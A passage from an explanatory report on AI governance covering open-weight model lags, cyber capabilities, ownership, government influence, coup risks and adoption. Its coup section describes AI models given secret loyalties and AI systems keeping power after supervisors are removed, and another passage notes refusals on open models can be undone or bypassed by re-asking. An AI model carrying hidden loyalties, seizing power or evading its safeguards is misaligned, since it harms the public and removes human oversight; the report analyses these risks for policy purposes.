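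Theft can spread capabilities without the usual delay. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might break into a leading developer and steal a model's parameters. The thief would avoid the cost of training and could take a model the owner had judged too dangerous to release. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, which favours states over small groups.

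### How far open models trail

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI measured the gap on its own index of general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, and AISI ran its own hacking tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

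| Source | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability: Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability: average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
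| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because of when the lag is measured. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. An average over several months will therefore be longer than the lag on release day.

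The choice of tests matters at least as much. Developers can train a model towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain why open models do so much worse on private ones. Even careful comparisons disagree. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, which puts it level with a closed model from that May. Using other tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that no open model matched GPT-4o, also released that May, until DeepSeek V3 in December.

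The lag also varies by subject, though assessments differ on how. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It was roughly level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, and with one from February 2026 at hacking. By that assessment, open models were closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general, whereas Epoch AI's two estimates suggest the opposite.

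These figures exclude unreleased models, so the time between a capability's first appearance and its open release is longer than the table suggests. But for defenders who depend on released models, the cybersecurity estimates are the most relevant, and it would be prudent to plan for the shorter end, about four months. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its latest tests suggest that the gap has broadly held since July.

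### The case for and against open release

Some benefits of open models depend on having the weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' data to the developer. A company can adapt one to a specialised task and rely on it for years, since nobody can withdraw or change its copy. Researchers can examine how a model works inside, and AISI uses open weights for some safety research. Open models also put pressure on prices. Willison found that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

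Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

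The main drawback of open release is the loss of control. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and repair a safeguard when someone gets around it. With an open model, the main safeguard left is training the model to refuse, and anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers did not need to undo it when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, because they could just ask again a few times. NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

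In the earlier harm expression, open release increases the number of people with access and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot recall an open one, there is a good argument for delay when a model has a new dangerous capability, especially if defenders can use the extra months. The argument is much weaker for a model that adds little to what people can already download. Developers can also get some of the benefit of scrutiny without publishing a model, by letting vetted researchers study it under controlled conditions.

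### Holding a model back: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic warned at the time that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

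In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence written for Epoch AI, Ho (2026) found that Mythos's ability to turn known flaws into working attacks had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of new flaws rose during Glasswing, but so did spending on the search, and a bigger search would have found more even with an older model. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview could exploit weakly protected systems, and AISI expected other models to gain the same ability.

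Glasswing let Anthropic choose who used its model and for what purpose. It also stopped outsiders from distilling the model, since they could not query it. But it did not constrain other developers. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement, and AISI counted both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it had ever seen. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

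Open models took longer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's newest simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out almost seven months after the Glasswing announcement, so defenders had a head start of at most about seven months over people using open models.

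People disagree about how much the head start mattered. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, with more attacks but no sudden change in risk. He pointed out that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, called "Black October", then strained emergency responders. Lambert largely stands by his view but is nervous. He notes that an attacker who has found a flaw must still complete several other steps.

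His evidence is weaker than it looks. GLM-5.3 appeared after defenders had spent months using stronger models to repair software, so a calm September is little evidence of what would have happened in April. GLM-5.3 may also have been less capable than Mythos Preview. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), though some scores on that index are based on only a few tests.

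### Removing dangerous material: Kimi K3.1 Pro

To make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro safer before release, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase between the two models.

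The size of that increase is remarkable. When UK and US government testers assessed K3 in July, it scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether a model can build a complete attack from a known flaw. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, closed most of the gap in about three months.

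Removing material has one advantage over refusals, which is that it affects every copy of the model and a user cannot restore the missing knowledge just by rephrasing a request. Someone with enough data and compute could train it back in. The larger problem is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, and Moonshot could not remove the ability to read and test unfamiliar code without ruining a coding model. The published version was still very capable. In AISI's tests on three new networks with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest one.

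The method might work better in biology, where a dangerous step can depend on specialised facts that have few other uses.

### The American response to Chinese models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

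That disagreement affects what enforcement could achieve. Blocking suspicious accounts would widen the gap if distillation explains most of Chinese developers' progress, but would only slow them a little if they mostly rely on their own research. American companies cannot take back answers they have already sold, and stricter customer checks also inconvenience legitimate customers.

A second response came on 20 November, when the Republican chairs of two committees of the House of Representatives published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies chose the models because they were good, cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called the use of these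 models a security risk and warned that replacing them later would take years. They recommended banning the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

The risk of using a Chinese model depends partly on how a company uses it. If the company runs the weights on its own machines, no data needs to go back to the Chinese developer. But the model could still have faults or hidden behaviour, and the company could come to rely on a foreign supplier for the next version. A ban on using such models in federal contract work would reduce those risks where a failure would do the most damage. It would not affect a criminal who has downloaded the same weights, or a company abroad.

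American rules also do little about the release of open models at home. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but it leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

The recommended alternative has only just become practical. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and the model is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's figures. A contractor that switched would give up some performance to get a domestic supplier. But nobody could recall any of the stronger American open models once they were released, and foreign developers and attackers could download them as easily as American firms could.

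## Ownership: who controls advanced AI and who receives the gains

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives that model away, but it keeps the staff, chip contracts and customers it needs to build the next one. Whoever owns these resources decides what to build and release, and receives the income. But control and income don't always go to the same party. A government can influence a release without owning shares in the developer, and a pension fund can earn money from a company it has no say in.

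### Control from chips to applications

| Layer | What the figure measures | Largest holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Contract chipmakers' sales, early 2026 | TSMC, 73% |
| Chip design | Total AI computing power, by designer | Nvidia, over 60% |
| Data centres | Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Google, about 25%; Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together, 71% |
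| Models | Use of working AI computing power, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 10–15%; the five best-resourced developers together, under half |

TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The 73% figure, from Counterpoint Research, includes chips for phones and cars, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. Its lead has been growing. By another firm's count, reported by Focus Taiwan, TSMC's share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, when Samsung came second with 7.2%. By the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's share had fallen to 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan.

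Most of the finished chips go to a few American companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five in the table owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% by the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

The developers of the best-known models mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Some suppliers are also competitors. Google has its own frontier models, and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier that refused to renew such a contract could hurt a rival, but it would also lose a very large customer.

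Applications range from chatbots to hospital software, so no single market share describes them. This layer is the easiest to enter, because a small firm can build a product on someone else's model. The firm then depends on a supplier that may launch a competing product.

The number of leading developers stays small mainly because they have to pay for development before they have any customers:

*Average cost per user = development cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user*

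Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and $10 a year to run for each user. With 500 million users, the average cost per user is $20, and with 50 million it is $110. The company with fewer users has to charge more for the same product or find investors to cover the difference.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Part of that pays for running models, so not all of it is needed to enter the market. But a newcomer would also have to compete for chips and electricity with companies that signed contracts years ahead. These costs limit the number of leading developers more than the number of companies selling models, because distillation and cheaper training let followers sell useful models for much less.

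The leading AI companies may pull further ahead. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. They could not keep quadrupling their compute for long after that, because AI investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, would then have to more than double annually.

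### Charters and investors

On paper, some developers limit what their investors can demand. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the company's board. OpenAI's non-profit parent appoints its directors. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can overrule all the other shareholders.

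OpenAI's history suggests that a charter is weaker than it looks when staff and investors oppose it. In November 2023 the non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. OpenAI had also capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest, so that any further gains would go to the non-profit. It abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The law adds little protection for outsiders, since only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

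Investors' influence may grow when these companies sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast and governments that their models are acceptably safe. In September OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model widely but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Limiting access cost OpenAI some short-term sales but may have protected its share offering, since a serious incident just before it would have cost investors far more.

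### The NSA's request: influence without ownership

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling US officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

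The New York Times first reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. The NSA had also wanted them to confine any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) replied in a joint statement on 5 December, confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and that they had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. But they announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They also brought forward the replacement of their own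 encryption to the first half of 2027. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the press accounts are right, the government got secrecy and tighter security, but no public commitment to stop. The companies had their own reasons to hide an attack on encryption, so outsiders can't tell how much the request affected what they did.

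VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but does not name the models or the legal authority. A company that needs federal contracts, permits and merger approvals has good reason to comply with a request even if no law requires it to. Outsiders then cannot check whether officials are reducing a danger or favouring one company.

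Some of this influence now comes through a public body. In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. The force began work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

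### How the gains divide

If an AI system can do the work of a bookkeeper who is paid £40,000 a year, and costs its supplier £2,000 a year to run, there is a gain of £38,000 a year to divide. A supplier without rivals can charge nearly £40,000 and keep almost all of the gain. If several suppliers offer equally good systems, the price falls towards £2,000 and the employer keeps the gain. If the employer also has strong competitors, it has to cut its own prices, and customers benefit. The bookkeeper may lose the job, and gains only as a customer, a shareholder or a recipient of public spending.

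Competition between AI suppliers affects who gets the money even when it doesn't change what AI can do. Competition from open-weight models, for example, moves income from developers to the firms and people who use AI.

Employee pay and benefits made up roughly half of US gross domestic income in 2026, a smaller share than in 2000, but the national statistics are hard to interpret.

The figure does not show that AI caused the fall, because labour's share was already lower in the 2010s than in 2000, well before most firms used AI. The other half of national income includes profit, but also tariffs and other taxes, the earnings of the self-employed and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If total income grows by 5% and pay by 4%, labour's share drops from 50% to 49.5%.

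AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers, if profits at chip and cloud companies grow faster than wages elsewhere. To separate these causes, economists would have to compare industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that did not. If labour's share fell much further in the early adopters, the case that AI adoption caused the fall would be far stronger.

Shareholders' gains are likely to go mostly to people who are already wealthy. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of household-held shares. How the gains are divided between countries depends heavily on who owns the developers and their suppliers. The Government Office for Science expects a large part of the gains to go to frontier companies, their investors and whoever controls key inputs. TSMC, which controls one of those inputs, increased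 its sales by 36% in 2025 to $122.5 billion. In the "Transformation Economy" scenario, AI displaces many workers while the profits largely go overseas, which leaves a country like the UK with the cost of supporting those workers and less income to tax.

### How a small group could seize power

Someone who wants to take power illegally normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI that can do their work removes this protection. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If 20 people and obedient software can do the same work, the chance rises to about 82%.

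Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. Someone inside a developer could give models a secret loyalty, which might pass to their successors if the models help build them. Or a small group could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also makes the case in AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which starts with how people stage coups without AI.

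One practical objection is that an early military coup is unlikely, because software cannot physically occupy a parliament building and armies are slow to adopt new equipment. However, past coups have often succeeded with a small part of an army. Exclusive access to advanced AI may also be brief if rivals catch up within months, but this offers less protection if AI research accelerates, because a lead of a few months then means a larger difference in capability.

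Another objection is that the argument assumes AI systems powerful enough to take over a country would hand power back to the person who gave the order. If they did, their alignment would in one sense have worked. But they might keep power for themselves, which would be much easier if the plotter had removed the people able to supervise them. This is a reason to doubt that a plot would end as planned, but it doesn't make the plot less dangerous for everyone else.

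The danger is hard to estimate because no such coup has occurred. But some precautions take little effort compared with the harm they could prevent. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and make sure no single executive can secretly alter a model. Governments can buy military AI from more than one supplier.

### The case for fewer owners

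Concentrated control may make a seizure of power easier, but a few developers are easier to supervise than many. A regulator can station inspectors at five companies but would struggle to do so at 100. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one skips an important safety test. If each independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 64% with 20.

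Having fewer developers may also reduce racing, because a company with a comfortable lead can delay a release and still stay ahead. The gap between competitors matters more than their number. Two companies a week apart may take more risks than one leader with ten distant followers. Even a merger of all the American developers would not end competition with China.

A regulator that oversees very few companies can also come to depend on them for expertise, and one mistake by a dominant developer affects nearly every user. The argument for few owners is easier to reconcile with the argument for divided control if control is divided inside each company. Five developers could be few enough to inspect, and control would still be divided if each needed the agreement of several people who do not answer to one another before training or deploying a dangerous system.

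### Forms of ownership

| Form | Who decides | Who receives the profit | Position in the US in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | Directors, founders and large investors | Shareholders | The current system |
| State shareholding | Mostly the same people, unless the shares carry enough votes | Shareholders and the public | Proposals for stakes of 5% to 50% |
| Public-private partnership | Company and government, as their contract provides | Both, as agreed | Agreements to test models before release |
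| Nationalisation | Ministers or a board they appoint | The state | Proposals only |
| Single centralised project | A government project with control of the necessary compute | Depends on the contracts | Proposals only |

Government ownership of shares in AI companies drew support from both American parties in 2026. In June Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading developers, and *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares and Anthropic would not. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). In July Altman suggested a government stake of 5% in each leading company, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*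 (Moon, 2026).

At OpenAI's $850 billion valuation, a 5% stake is worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. That stake would give the public little money and almost no control. It might also make the government more reluctant to regulate, since a rule that delayed a release would reduce the value of its shares. A 50% stake would be worth about $1,250 for each American and could give the public real control, but it would also increase the conflict of interest.

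Supporters of nationalisation object to private control itself. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Adam Thierer disagrees in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that every major communications technology has prompted calls for political control on grounds such as safety and jobs. That history is a reason to be cautious about such calls, but it does not show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies. The stronger objection to nationalisation is that a government that owned every frontier model would already have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear could enable a coup.

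A government could set up a centralised project without buying the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a US president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of compute. If the project took enough chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

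Such a project could end the domestic race and protect models better against theft, which private companies may be unable to prevent when the thief is a determined state. It would also remove the competitors who might expose its mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes substitutes for that outside pressure, all of which a president in a hurry could leave out. They are a technically qualified board with binding legal powers, protected ways for staff to dissent, thresholds that trigger a pause, and plans for an attempted power grab from within.

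### Tools that change ownership or share its income

Competition law works fastest when it stops a deal. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Cases against existing monopolies take years. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge did not set remedies until September 2025. The judge banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for the Gemini AI app, but did not break up the company.

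Partnerships can fall outside merger rules. In March 2025, the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for review. Competition law also cannot make frontier training cheap, so splitting a developer in two might create two weaker companies that both fall behind. It can also hinder safety if it deters rivals from agreeing on precautions.

A tax can start almost at once. The UK announced a levy on the windfall profits of oil and gas producers in May 2022 and applied it from the same day. Such a tax usually falls on profit above a normal return:

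*Windfall tax = rate × (profit − normal return on capital)*

Under a 35% tax on profits above a normal return, a company with £100 billion of capital, a normal return of 10% and a profit of £30 billion would pay £7 billion. But a developer that spends all its revenue on compute has no profit to tax. If only one in four developers succeeds, investors need large profits from the winner to make up for their losses on the others, and a high rate will discourage some investors. A broader tax on capital income would reach chipmakers and cloud companies too, but it would also fall on investment unrelated to AI.

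Countries without frontier AI developers have less freedom to tax those companies. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. No country has yet shown that it can collect a substantial tax on AI profits made mainly abroad.

Governments can acquire public stakes in companies quickly when they have something to exchange. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of Intel in return for grants it had mostly already promised. It had no similar grants to AI developers that it could exchange for shares, and Stan reported that as of June no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in them. Even a completed deal would bring in little money until the companies paid dividends or the government sold its shares.

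Publicly owned compute takes longer to set up, but it gives universities and small firms an alternative to renting from the largest companies. The UK's Isambard-AI opened 22 months after the government announced it. It provides roughly 0.03% of the world's AI computing power, which is far too little to affect who controls the most advanced AI.

Two US states have already set conditions on how an AI company is governed. OpenAI could restructure in 2025 only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, did not object. After about a year of negotiation, they obtained terms that allow a safety committee of the non-profit to halt a release and require directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. The attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity and wanted to change its structure. A legislature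 would have to pass a law to impose similar conditions on Google or Meta.

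## Use: how much work and judgement is handed to AI

The owner of an AI system decides what to release, but the system has little effect until someone gives it work. A model that can write a hospital discharge letter in five seconds saves no time if doctors keep writing their own. The effect depends as much on which tasks people hand over and how much autonomy they allow as on how many people use the system. If everyone in an office uses a chatbot only to find one synonym a week, adoption is 100% but the office runs much as it did before.

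### How many people and firms use AI

In July 2026 OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. Its count for ChatGPT has since reached 1.2 billion a week, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1%, while the United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked only 21st, at 31.3%.

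Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses of every size whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and most businesses are small. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the answers. The UK's statistics office, ONS, publishes a figure for firms with at least ten staff. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that paid for an AI product. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which over a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

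| Source | Who counts as a user | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks, September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more staff, June 2026 | About 35% |
| St. Louis Fed | US businesses that paid for AI, September 2026 | Over half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, according to their executives | 69% |
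| Benaich, citing McKinsey | Respondents' organisations, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to AI use at a typical firm, but it understates the share of people who work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

The share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026. Comparisons with earlier figures are risky because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It changed the wording again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

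### Which tasks, and with how much autonomy

A national survey described by Nordqvist (2026) in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* found that 45.2% of employed Americans used AI for work in May 2026. But AI use took up only 6.3% of all working hours and saved 2.2%. If users work average hours, they spend on average about 14% of their working week with AI and save about 5%, or two hours in a 40-hour week. A study reported by Chalfant (2026) in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* found that only 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly.

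Most of the work handed to AI involves text. The leading tasks in the Census working paper are writing, document analysis and searching for information. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Frequent users told the polling company Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

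Autonomy is harder to measure, and no national survey tracks it well. About two-thirds of the American firms that use AI told the Census Bureau they use it only to assist with tasks that people still do. At the other extreme, Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week without a human driver, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

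Software shows how quickly a firm can hand more of its work and judgement to AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. The share of all changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The number of changes also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went through without human review as before.

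### Where gains disappear between task and outcome

In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which met the target.

How much of this increase AI caused is less certain. The main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, based on comparing each developer before and after adopting AI with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at once in early 2026, perhaps because of better models or for unrelated reasons. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with practice. Heavy users gained far more than average users, and light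 users gained nothing.

Reviewers became the bottleneck because their number grew by half while the work tripled, so the company sent more of it to automated reviewers. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out faults that take years to matter, such as code that nobody on the staff understands.

A pull request is also still several steps away from a product that someone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through the later steps, matching each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The gain shrank at every stage:

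| Stage of production | Output with all types of AI tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions | 1.3 times |

Four large app marketplaces gained new apps to varying degrees, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies write for themselves, where results could be better.

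Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard production formula, in which AI's output and human effort both feed the next stage. With equal weights, and human effort held constant at 1, it becomes:

*Output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)*

The exponent of −3 comes from the estimate that people and AI substitute poorly for each other. Doubling AI output raises the stage's output by 21%. A tenfold increase raises it by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing beyond that. The equal weights are illustrative, but the stage's output has a ceiling whatever the weights, much as faster coding alone can speed up AI research only so far.

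Business surveys fit this account. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, most firms that used AI thought their staff had become more productive, but most had seen no change in revenue.

### A measured benefit: breast cancer screening

AI is more likely to improve the final outcome when it reduces the work at the stage that delays all the others. In Swedish breast screening, that stage is reading the scans, because two radiologists normally read each one and radiologists are scarce.

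*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard | Statistically significant? |
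|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The researchers designed the trial to check that AI did not raise the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings by more than 20%. The number was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed the test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 and 93 cases is too small to support that claim.

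*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial also did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnoses. Even so, finding more cancers with little more than half the reading is strong evidence of a real benefit.

### When AI replaces workers

AI replaces a worker when it can do everything an employer pays that person for, or so much of it that colleagues can take over the rest. If it does only part of the job, each worker produces more, and the number of jobs then depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If prices fall in line with labour costs:

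*Jobs after ÷ jobs before = (output per worker after ÷ before)^(price sensitivity − 1)*

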